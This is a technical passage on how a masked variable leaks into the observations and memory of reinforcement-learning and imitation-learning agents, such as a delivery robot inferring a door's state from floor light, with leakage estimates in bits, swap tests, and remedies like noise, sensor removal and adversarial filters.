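Over ten steps, the same position error is divided by 0.2 seconds instead of 0.02. If the speed is constant, the error in the estimated speed falls to 0.035 m/s. Fitting a straight line through all 11 readings reduces it further, to 0.024 m/s.

The information in bits depends on how much the speed varies. If speeds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the information is

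½ log₂(1 + 0.5² / error²)

This gives 0.79 bits for two successive readings and 3.83 bits for two readings ten steps apart.

A longer span doesn't always help. If the robot accelerates at 2 m/s², its average speed over ten steps lags its current speed by 0.2 m/s, far more than the noise. An average over four steps has a total error of about 0.12 m/s. An agent could do better by estimating the acceleration too, but that is harder to learn.

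These limits help the designer interpret a probe's accuracy. If the probe predicts a constant speed to within 0.04 m/s, the agent's memory must combine readings from many steps, because two successive readings don't contain enough information. In a simulator without noise, two readings are enough, so the same result wouldn't show that the memory combines more than two.

### Comparing returns

Researchers usually test use indirectly, by comparing the returns of three agents. One observes everything, one has masked observations and no memory, and one has masked observations with memory. The share of the loss that memory recovers is

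recovered share = (R_memory − R_no memory) / (R_full − R_no memory)

If the three returns are 850 with memory, 400 without and 1,000 with full observations, memory recovers 75% of the loss.

The comparison is fair only if the agents are otherwise alike. They often weren't in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, which introduces a test suite called POBAX. In its tests on simulated bodies, recurrent agents with positions or velocities masked beat memoryless agents with full observations more often than not, for example when the recurrent agents observed only the positions of the ant or the two-legged walker. The recurrent agents had less information, so their advantage must have come from something else, such as a network type that was easier to train.

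The researchers dealt with this by giving the full-observation agent a recurrent network too. Over 30 runs on two bodies, the walker and a running "half-cheetah", the agents then ranked as expected, with the velocity-only agent with memory doing better than the memoryless agent but worse than the full-observation agent. Wider networks also raised returns on the velocity-only walker, so all agents in a comparison should have the same width.

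The score of an agent with full observation can also be too high a ceiling. POBAX includes the game Battleship, in which the agent fires at hidden ships and observes only whether its last shot hit. An agent with perfect memory would know the result of every shot so far, but not where the ships are. Compared with an agent that sees the ships, it would seem to have partly failed even if it used the history perfectly. POBAX instead used the average score of the best strategy based on beliefs about where the ships are.

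### Results on masked bodies

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation*, removed groups of readings from a simulated humanoid. The full observation has 348 numbers: 22 for position, 101 for velocity, 130 for mass and inertia, and 95 for forces. They always kept the positions. Their agent reads a fixed number of past observations all at once through a network they call a history encoder. They compared it with two recurrent methods, one based on LSTM cells and the other on differential equations. The average returns over the last quarter of training were:

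| Readings removed | LSTM method, 1 million steps | Differential-equation method, 1 million steps | History encoder, 1 million steps | History encoder, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 1,189 | 1,230 | 3,658 | 4,573 |
| Mass and inertia | 528 | 525 | 4,248 | 4,387 |
| Force | 1,041 | 1,284 | 5,017 | 5,776 |
| Velocity, mass and inertia | Not tested | Not tested | 975 | 2,978 |
| Velocity and force | Not tested | Not tested | 1,382 | 1,309 |
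| Mass, inertia and force | Not tested | Not tested | 4,537 | 5,176 |

A standard learner with all 348 numbers averaged 4,092 after 1 million steps.

With only the velocity readings removed, the recurrent methods reached less than a third of that figure, and the history encoder reached 89% of it. All three had the same readings, so the recurrent methods can't have failed because the mask hid the velocity. The method based on differential equations had previously done well on simpler bodies using only positions, which makes it an especially misleading test here.

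Without velocity and force readings, the agent's return stayed near 1,300 even after 3 million steps. Wang and Chen attribute this to position, mass and inertia not providing enough information to infer the body's full motion. That may be right for parts of the motion, but the agent had the same joint positions as when only velocity was missing, and those positions contain just as much information about joint speeds in both tests. The agent may have failed to learn to use that information.

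Wang and Chen hypothesize that their encoder reconstructs the missing quantities, but they report no probe. Their table also lacks a masked agent without memory, so it doesn't show how much of the return depends on memory. The encoder may have had little to reconstruct for mass. If every episode uses the same body, the masses have zero entropy, and the network can learn to control that body without inferring anything from its history.

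They also tested one trained agent after changing the mass of various body parts by up to half. Its average returns ranged from 5,493 to 6,698. The agent coped with the new masses, but a gait that works for both light and heavy limbs would produce the same result without any estimate of mass.

*Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* compared its streaming learner with a batch learner on four bodies, each with either positions or velocities masked. The streaming learner matched the batch learner on the half-cheetah with positions only, where both finished near 2,000, and trailed it in five other tests. On the walker, the streaming learner failed with positions only, as described earlier, but with velocities only it quickly reached about 800 and finished ahead of the batch learner.

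Taken at face value, the two walker results would mean that velocities reveal position better than positions reveal velocity, the reverse of what the physics suggests.

A simpler task in the same paper separates whether information is available from whether the agent learns to use it. The agent sees a two-valued cue at the first step and must reproduce it after a delay of 2 to 128 steps. The history contains the full bit however long the delay is. Three learners scored close to zero once the delay exceeded 16 steps, while a fourth stayed near the maximum up to 48 steps. The fourth had the same network as one of the other three and differed from it only in how it calculated the effect of earlier steps on the current memory during training.

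### Why return doesn't settle the question

An agent can recover most of its lost return without recovering the masked variable. Suppose a delivery takes 20 seconds through an open door and 21 seconds by a detour that is always clear. If the robot tries the door and finds it closed, the delivery takes 40 seconds. The door is open half the time. A robot that observes the door's state averages 20.5 seconds, and one that always tries the door averages 30. If training with memory leads the robot to take the detour every time, it averages 21 seconds. This recovers about 95% of the 9.5-second difference, even though the robot's choice of route doesn't depend on the door's state.

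Masking can also raise the return just by reducing the number of inputs. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, added 40 irrelevant variables to the observations in 12 control tasks. On average, three standard learners did worse with the added variables than with the relevant ones alone. Letting the network learn a weight for each input from reward alone closed much of the gap. The humanoid without force readings may also have benefited from having fewer inputs. After 1 million steps it scored 23% more than the standard learner with full observations, though the two also had different networks.

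Masking during training can improve an agent even when nothing is masked at test time. In *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, Islam and Huber (2026) hid random patches of the camera image during training only. In three of four tasks, agents trained this way got higher returns than agents trained on whole images when both were tested on whole images. They had no masked variable to infer during the test, so inference can't explain their higher returns.

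A low return is also hard to interpret. The learner may have stored the information without learning how to act on it, or the task may have been too hard for other reasons. A high return is easier to interpret in the T-Maze because there is only one way to earn it. Other tests can share this property if the best action depends on M and no fixed strategy scores well.

### The swap test

The most direct test of whether the agent uses the masked variable M is to change the proxy while holding M fixed, then change M while holding the proxy fixed, and see which change alters the agent's actions.

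For the delivery robot, the proxy is the light on the corridor floor. In a simulator, the designer can put a lamp in the corridor to produce the light when the door is closed, and block the light when the door is open. On a real robot, a lamp and a curtain would do. The robot then chooses a route at a junction, before it gets close enough to touch the door. With 100 episodes for each combination, the results might be:

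| Door | Light on the floor | Robot chooses the route through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | 90% |
| Open | No | 12% |
| Closed | Yes | 88% |
| Closed | No | 10% |

The robot's choice depends on the light. Changing the light shifts the choice by 78 percentage points, while changing the door shifts it by 2.

The designer can also express the result in bits. Averaged over the door's state, the robot chooses the route through the door 89% of the time with the light and 11% without it. If both light conditions are equally common, the light contributes 0.50 bits to the choice. In normal use, where the light agrees with the door 90% of the time, the robot would choose that route 82% of the time when the door is open and 18% when it is closed. Someone who saw only which way the robot turned would therefore gain 0.32 bits about the door, compared with 0.531 bits from seeing the light.

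Changing the door while the light stays fixed can reveal leaks that nobody has listed. If the designer held every retained observation fixed, the robot would receive the same inputs whatever the door's state, so its behaviour couldn't depend on the door. If its choices follow the door when only the light is fixed, another observation is carrying the information, perhaps the noise from the next room.

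The designer has to change the light from the moment it first comes into view. If the designer edits only the last frame, the robot's memory still holds the earlier ones, and a robot that relies on them will appear to ignore the light. An edit can also affect the robot's choices for reasons unrelated to the door. To rule this out, the designer should make a similar change elsewhere, such as lighting a patch of wall that has nothing to do with the door, and check that the robot's choices stay the same. This check matters most if the proxy and M always agreed in training, because every swapped scene is then unfamiliar.

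The designer needs to change redundant proxies together. If two cameras view the same patch of light and the designer alters only one image, the robot receives conflicting evidence and may follow the unaltered camera. The designer would then wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't use the altered one.

The same method works for velocity. In the earlier example, moving the previous position reading back by 0.01 metres raises the apparent speed from 1.5 to 2.0 m/s without changing the true speed. If the agent brakes as it normally does at 2.0 m/s, it is using the difference between readings.

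To test whether stored information affects actions, the designer can swap memories instead of observations. The designer copies the memory from an open-door episode into a robot facing a closed door, leaves the current observation unchanged, and checks whether the robot acts as if the door were open. The copied memory also contains everything else the first robot stored, such as its position, so the two episodes should match in everything except the door. Copying memory between two closed-door episodes serves as a control.

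Ruling out a small effect takes many trials. In the route example, the difference between open and closed doors with the light on is 2 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points, so the robot might have a weak second cue or none. Measuring that difference to within 2 points with 95% confidence would take about 2,000 episodes for each combination. Comparing the network's probabilities for each route in pairs of scenes that differ only in the door would usually take far fewer.

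## Reducing leakage and testing again

A designer whose mask fails the test can remove the sensor that carries the proxy, coarsen its readings, add noise to them or shorten the agent's memory. They can also train a filter that removes information about M before the observations reach the agent. Each of these is a computation on the observations, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about M to a given recording. The designer can also break the link between M and the proxy in the simulator. That changes what the agent learns, but the proxy remains informative in any real building where the link holds.

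Any remedy can also change how the agent behaves. A robot that loses its view of the floor might start driving up to the door to find out whether it is open. Leakage through the camera would then fall to zero, and leakage through collisions would rise. The designer therefore has to test a remedy on data from an agent trained with it, as well as on old recordings.

### Removing or coarsening a sensor

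Removing a sensor stops every leak through it, but the agent loses everything else the sensor provided. A delivery robot without a camera can't read shelf labels. The designer could instead black out only the part of the image that shows the patch of light. The black area has to be the same in every frame, because if the software blacks out the floor only when light appears, the black patch shows that the door is open.

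Removing one feature usually fails because another carries the same information, as when two cameras face the same patch of light. The designer should remove the whole group of redundant features, then test the remaining ones for leakage.

Coarsening a sensor's readings keeps part of their usefulness. Suppose a robot receives a door's hinge angle as one of 64 equally likely values, but only needs to determine whether it can fit through. Replacing the angle with a yes-or-no reading cuts the leakage about the angle from 6 bits to at most 1.

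Rounding is a weaker defence if the agent gets many noisy readings. Suppose the floor's average brightness is 100.1 with the door closed and 100.4 with it open, and the camera rounds to whole numbers. Without noise, both round to 100 and the cue disappears. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each frame, the camera reports 101 or more in 21% of frames when the door is closed and 42% when it is open. Counting those frames over 100 steps identifies the door's state about 99% of the time, so noise that the designer might expect to help undoes the rounding.

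### Adding noise

Return to the light that agrees with the door 90% of the time, and suppose the robot's software reports the opposite of what the camera detects in a quarter of readings. A reading then agrees with the door if the light was right and the software left it alone, or if the light was wrong and the software flipped it:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

I(M; O) = 1 − H(0.3) = 0.119 bits

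The leakage from one reading has fallen from 0.531 bits to 0.119. But suppose the light stays the same throughout an episode and the software decides afresh at each step whether to flip it. An agent with memory can compare the readings, and the flips average out:

| Readings the agent remembers | Leakage with a new flip at each step (bits) | Leakage with one flip per episode (bits) |
|---|---|---|
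| 1 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.262 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.517 | 0.119 |

The middle column approaches 0.531 bits instead of 1 because the agent is recovering the light, which still disagrees with the door in 10% of episodes.

In the last column, the software decides once, at the start of the episode, and treats every reading the same way. Further readings repeat the first one, so memory doesn't help. This version can still fail if the agent keeps its memory between episodes and the door doesn't change, because each episode then supplies a new draw. It also fails if two cameras view the same light and the software draws a separate flip for each. If the agent can tell from the rest of the image that the software has altered the floor, it can reverse the change.

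To bring this cue below 0.01 bits, the software has to randomly flip about 43% of the light readings. The readings would then be correct only about 57% of the time, which is a problem if the robot needs them for anything else.

### Breaking the correlation in the simulator

In a simulator, the designer can switch the light on and off independently of the door. An agent trained there gains nothing by following the light, because the light no longer predicts the door. Ellis and colleagues did something similar for timing by varying the starting positions in StarCraft.

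Partial randomisation leaves a smaller cue. If the light agrees with the door 90% of the time in half the training episodes and is random in the rest, it agrees 70% of the time overall. The light still carries 0.119 bits of information about the door, and an agent may learn to use it.

*It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) gives a detailed recipe for altering the camera images of robot arms that learn from demonstrations, while keeping the task state and the correct action the same. It uses four kinds of change, including lighting and shadow, each at four levels of severity, plus six combinations, for a total of 22 conditions. The levels are not comparable between kinds, so the most severe lighting change may be easier to cope with than the most severe change of another kind. A designer who copies this approach should check which changes alter the proxy.

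This remedy makes training harder because the agent has to cope with more varied scenes. Its main weakness is that it does not change real observations. A light under a real door still shows that the door is open, so anyone who reads the robot's logs can learn the door's state. An agent that keeps learning after deployment can also discover the cue. The remedy suits a mask that imitates a robot with fewer sensors, but it is useless for protecting privacy.

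### Shortening the memory

Limiting the agent to its last few observations removes cues that build up over time. If the robot passes the two staircase switches ten frames apart, a five-frame memory never holds both, so it carries no information about the lamp. The limit also makes fresh noise effective again, because the agent can't average many readings.

Limiting an agent's memory can greatly reduce its performance. The blind navigation agents did better with each increase in memory up to about 1,000 steps. An agent can also keep information outside its memory, as in the coloured maze, where its location revealed which signal it had seen.

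Another option is to train the memory to drop information the agent no longer needs. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured this while the agent had to remember only one cue. Before a training stage called annealing, the memory also held 0.56 of a possible 2 bits about which quarter of its range the starting x-position fell in. After annealing, it held 0.01 to 0.03 bits. The extra information could help predict the agent's later actions, so ordinary training can favor keeping it.

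### A brake light that misleads the driver

Imitation learning provides the most direct tests of these remedies. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from the observations in the expert's demonstrations. Researchers in this field want to stop the network from relying on a misleading feature. They judge success by the agent's performance and seldom measure the leak in bits.

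de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking in the recordings by checking the light. On the road, it then brakes only if the light is already on. A network with the dashboard masked has to watch for pedestrians, and drives better.

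To test the effect, the researchers trained identical networks on several simulated tasks and Atari games, with and without the expert's previous action added to the observations. In Pong, the networks that received the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when they played, so a designer who checked only the prediction error would have kept the harmful feature.

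Their remedy is to search for the right mask. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible masks, or over a billion for the 30 features they used in Pong. They trained one network on randomly masked inputs and also gave it the mask, so it could act under any mask. They then ran it with different masks and used the resulting rewards to estimate which features to keep. Within tens of episodes on two simple control tasks, this method performed nearly as well as networks without the misleading feature.

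The search works only if each feature represents one thing. When the researchers mixed the features of one task with a fixed rotation, the average reward after the same search fell from −137 to −145. With a version of the search that asked the expert for advice instead, the reward fell from −140 to −165. The rotation is invertible, so it removed no information, but no mask could then delete the previous action without damaging something useful.

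A simpler approach hides random objects during training instead of searching for the right mask. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) groups parts of the image by appearance and drops whole groups at random. Across 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, the average score rose from 73.2% of a human's to 105.6%, though the median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%. Training took six hours instead of three. The agent still sees the printed action when it plays, so the method only discourages the agent from relying on it.

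### The copycat problem

Deleting the previous action from the input may not hide it, because a network can recover the action by comparing two successive frames (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*). This is the action-outcome leak again, with the action as the masked variable.

A network can learn the shortcut of copying the previous action. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and the driver waits at a red light for the first 50 and accelerates for the rest. A network that always repeats the previous action is right in 98 of the 99 frames that have a predecessor, but it would never start moving if it drove the car itself.

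To check for copying, the researchers trained networks to imitate experts on six simulated bodies, using the last two observations. They then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The imitators were more predictable than the experts in every task. On the humanoid, the squared prediction error was about 39 times smaller for the imitator than for the expert. The more an imitator's predictability exceeded the expert's, the worse it tended to perform. Some imitators of a running half-cheetah never left their resting position.

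De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from an earlier study that show the same pattern. Access to the car's past positions improved predictions on recordings, but the car covered 46% less distance and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. Results varied widely between runs, so the collision figures are less certain than they look.

Wen and colleagues tried to remove the previous action with an adversary. One network, the encoder, compresses the observations into a code z, and another chooses the action from z. The adversary tries to recover the previous action from z. Training rewards the encoder for making the adversary fail:

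loss = action error + λ × (size of the code) − α × (adversary's error)

The middle term penalises the encoder for passing on more information than it needs. λ and α set the weight of each penalty.

Removing everything about the previous action would make the task impossible, because the next action is usually the same. Suppose a driver has two equally common actions and repeats the last one 95% of the time. The next action alone then carries 0.714 bits about the previous one, and any code that predicts the next action perfectly has to carry at least as much. The researchers therefore gave the adversary the correct next action as well. It can earn nothing from information the two actions share, so the encoder is under pressure to remove only the excess:

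I(previous action; z | next action)

They report significantly better performance across their tasks. But this filter leaves in far too much information for a designer with a privacy requirement, because it is designed to keep those 0.714 bits.

Later methods mostly weaken the shortcut during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one that drops the car's past positions from half of the training examples and another that penalises leaked information about past actions.

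### Choosing the mask from the starting state

Running an unfinished driving policy to find the right mask can be dangerous. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* by changing only how the expert's demonstrations begin.

They set the starting state at random, so nothing earlier can have influenced it. They then let the expert act and, for each learned feature of the image, look for a part of the starting state that both the feature and the expert's next few actions depend on. If they find none, they mask the feature. This procedure would fail later in an episode, because almost everything shares a past cause by then.

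In one experiment, an expert balanced a pole on a moving cart, and a coloured square in the image showed its last action. A network compressed the image into three features, two describing the cart and pole and one describing the square. The square's feature barely depended on the random starting state, so the procedure masked it. The resulting imitator did much better than one without a mask and nearly as well as one whose square the researchers had covered by hand. On a two-jointed arm, a gap remained, which the researchers attributed to features that still mixed the misleading signal with useful ones.

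Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under several assumptions, their procedure never masks a feature that influences the expert. It may still leave a misleading feature unmasked, which is safer than masking a useful one if the goal is a competent imitator, but more dangerous if M has to stay hidden. More recent work still needs separable features. *TransMASK* (2026) learns from demonstrations which parts of a robot's state to suppress, and also assumes that the relevant and irrelevant parts are already separate.

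An expert who can observe M creates a further problem. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, study experts who know something the imitator doesn't. They show that the imitator's best policy is the average of what the expert would do, given the history:

π(h) = E[expert's action | h]

If the expert turns back from closed doors, this policy turns back whenever the history suggests that the door is closed. Training on such demonstrations teaches the agent to infer M, so a designer who wants M hidden should use demonstrators who see only the retained observations.

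The paper also handles disturbances, such as wind, that affect both the recorded actions and the states. It assumes that they fade after a known number of steps and corrects for them using only older history. This improves the imitation but does nothing to stop the agent from inferring M.

### Filtering features that are truly correlated

A filter works poorly when M is correlated with something the agent needs. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) trained agents to control one of two bodies, such as a narrow cart with a long pole or a wide cart with a short one. One body was blue in 95% of its episodes, and the other was green in 95% of its episodes. The colour therefore carried 0.714 bits of information about the body, and agents learned to rely on it.

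A common remedy is to penalise mutual information between the features in the agent's code. But accurate features for colour and pole length have to share 0.714 bits, so the penalty pushes the network to distort one of them. The researchers instead penalised the information a feature z shares with all the others, z′, once the previous value of z and the previous action are known:

I(zₜ; z′ₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

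The pole's length doesn't change during an episode, so the colour adds no information about the length if you already know its value one step ago. This quantity can therefore reach zero while both features stay accurate.

During training, a second network learns to distinguish real combinations of features from shuffled ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The shuffling swaps values only between moments with similar previous features and actions, which preserves the legitimate correlation.

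When the correlation between colour and body changed, the learner with the penalty earned returns 77% higher on average than the same learner without it. On the cart task, the version with ordinary mutual information did worse. Across 216 colours that the agents had never seen, the average return rose from 220 to 692. Run time increased by 67%. In theory, the penalty should account for the whole history, but Dunion and colleagues used only the last step because longer histories slowed learning. A correlation that spans many steps might therefore survive.

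The code still contains the colour, which reveals the body 95% of the time in the original setting. Separating the features only makes it possible to delete one cleanly.

The same idea applies to information the robot is allowed to use, such as its clock reading. An ordinary adversary would push the filter to remove that reading along with the light. If the adversary also receives the clock reading as an input, the filter gains only by removing the information that the light adds beyond the clock reading.

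Even a well-designed penalty can remove useful information. *CLAW* (2026) trains a model to summarise a robot's actions from video, and penalises summaries that predict the next frame on their own. If the robot's commands are target joint positions, an accurate summary has to predict where the arm will be. The paper found no sign that the penalty erased this information, but didn't test agents that control the whole scene.

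### Testing a filter with a fresh decoder

An adversary's 50% accuracy at the end of training is weak evidence that the filter works, because the filter learned to keep that one network from predicting the masked variable and may have done so without removing any information.

Suppose the filter outputs two bits that match when the door is open and differ when it is closed, and each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either case. As with the staircase lamp, a linear adversary can't do better than chance, but a small nonlinear network identifies the door's state every time.

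The same false result can occur if the filter keeps changing its representation during training. For example, it might represent an open door with a high number until the adversary learns this, then switch to a low number. The adversary has to relearn the representation after each switch, so its average accuracy stays near 50%. Once training stops, the representation is fixed, and a new decoder can learn it.

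The designer should therefore freeze the filter, pass new episodes through it and train several decoders from scratch. At least one should be larger than the adversary and of a different type. The decoders should receive the whole history of filtered observations, because a filter that hides M in each frame may leave it recoverable from the sequence. They should also receive any input that bypasses the filter, such as the list of allowed actions. To check that the decoders are strong enough, the designer can plant a known bit in the filter's output and see whether they recover it.

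### Hiding an object for the whole episode

Deleting an object from selected frames hides almost nothing about its distance if that distance can be estimated from neighbouring frames. For example, if a parcel on a conveyor belt is 2.0 metres away in one frame and 2.2 metres away two frames later, it was probably about 2.1 metres away in the frame between them.

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents this kind of leakage when training a model to predict how objects move. It hides an object's state in every frame of the model's past window except the earliest, which identifies the object. The model then can't infer the hidden state from neighbouring frames and has to rely on the other objects.

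They compared this with hiding scattered states and hiding continuous stretches in a task where a robot pushes a block to a target. The success rates were:

| Share hidden in training | Whole objects | Scattered states | Continuous stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88.67% | 84.67% | 55.33% |
| 50% | 82.67% | 84.00% | 5.33% |

These figures measure how useful each kind of training was, not leakage, because the model observed every object during the test. Scattered hiding did slightly better at 50%. On questions about colliding objects, the three methods scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other when they hid four of seven objects or an equivalent share. The case for hiding the whole trajectory rests more on the arithmetic of the parcel than on these results.

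Information about the hidden object can still leak in two ways. The single visible frame shows its starting position, so a designer who needs strict masking has to remove that frame too. The other objects also react to the hidden one. If a ball suddenly changes direction in apparently empty space, it has probably hit something. Nam and colleagues depend on such evidence to train their model, so their method is a good way to teach an agent to infer a hidden object.

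### When the task needs the variable

No remedy can hide M from an agent that needs a feature that determines M. If a robot needs the hinge angle to steer through a door without scraping it, that angle also reveals whether the door is open. The designer can withhold the angle and accept worse performance, or count it as permitted knowledge and accept the leak.

In less extreme cases, the designer can calculate the price. Suppose a delivery takes 20 seconds through an open door and 30 by a detour. If the robot tries the door and finds it closed, it takes 50 seconds in total. The door is open half the time, and the robot has a single cue before it chooses. The best average times are:

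| Accuracy of the cue | Leakage before choosing (bits) | Average delivery time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 26.5 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 29.5 |
| 67% or less | 0.082 or less | 30 |

With the 90% cue, for example, the robot tries the door when the floor is lit, which takes 23 seconds on average, and otherwise takes the 30-second detour. Flipping a quarter of the readings adds 3 seconds to the overall average. Removing the light adds only another half second, because a cue that is right less than two-thirds of the time isn't worth following.

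The table is also a reason to distrust a remedy that doesn't affect performance. If the designer masks the light and the average stays at 26.5 seconds, the robot has probably found another cue.

### The order of retesting

The designer can first test removal, coarsening, noise, shorter memory and filtering on the existing log, by applying each remedy to the stored observations and training new decoders on the result. This takes no new data, and a remedy that fails here doesn't need further testing.

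If a remedy passes, the designer trains a new agent with it from scratch, because an agent trained on the old observations may behave strangely when they change. The designer then collects new logs from the new agent, the random policy and the policy that seeks information about M, and estimates the leakage from each. After that, the designer probes the new agent's memory and repeats the swap test. Finally, the designer measures the return to see how much the remedy reduced it.

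The final leakage estimate should use episodes that were not used to choose the remedy. Suppose a test wrongly passes a leaky mask 5% of the time. A designer who tries 20 ineffective remedies, testing each on independent data, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

Later changes can reopen a leak in a mask that has passed:

- **A new sensor.** The designer has to test it together with the existing ones, since it may complete a pair like the staircase switches. A software update counts as a new sensor if it changes the output, for example from one LiDAR depth per pixel to the full histogram.
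- **A longer memory.** If the log contains complete episodes, the designer can start by training decoders on longer histories from it. Noise that changes at every step needs particular attention.
- **A new policy.** This requires new data, even if the sensors and memory are the same. An agent that keeps learning after deployment needs a retest at regular intervals.
- **A new site.** The designer has to collect natural data there, because the correlations may differ. A warehouse without skylights has no link between brightness and a wet ramp, but its lights might switch on whenever someone opens the door.
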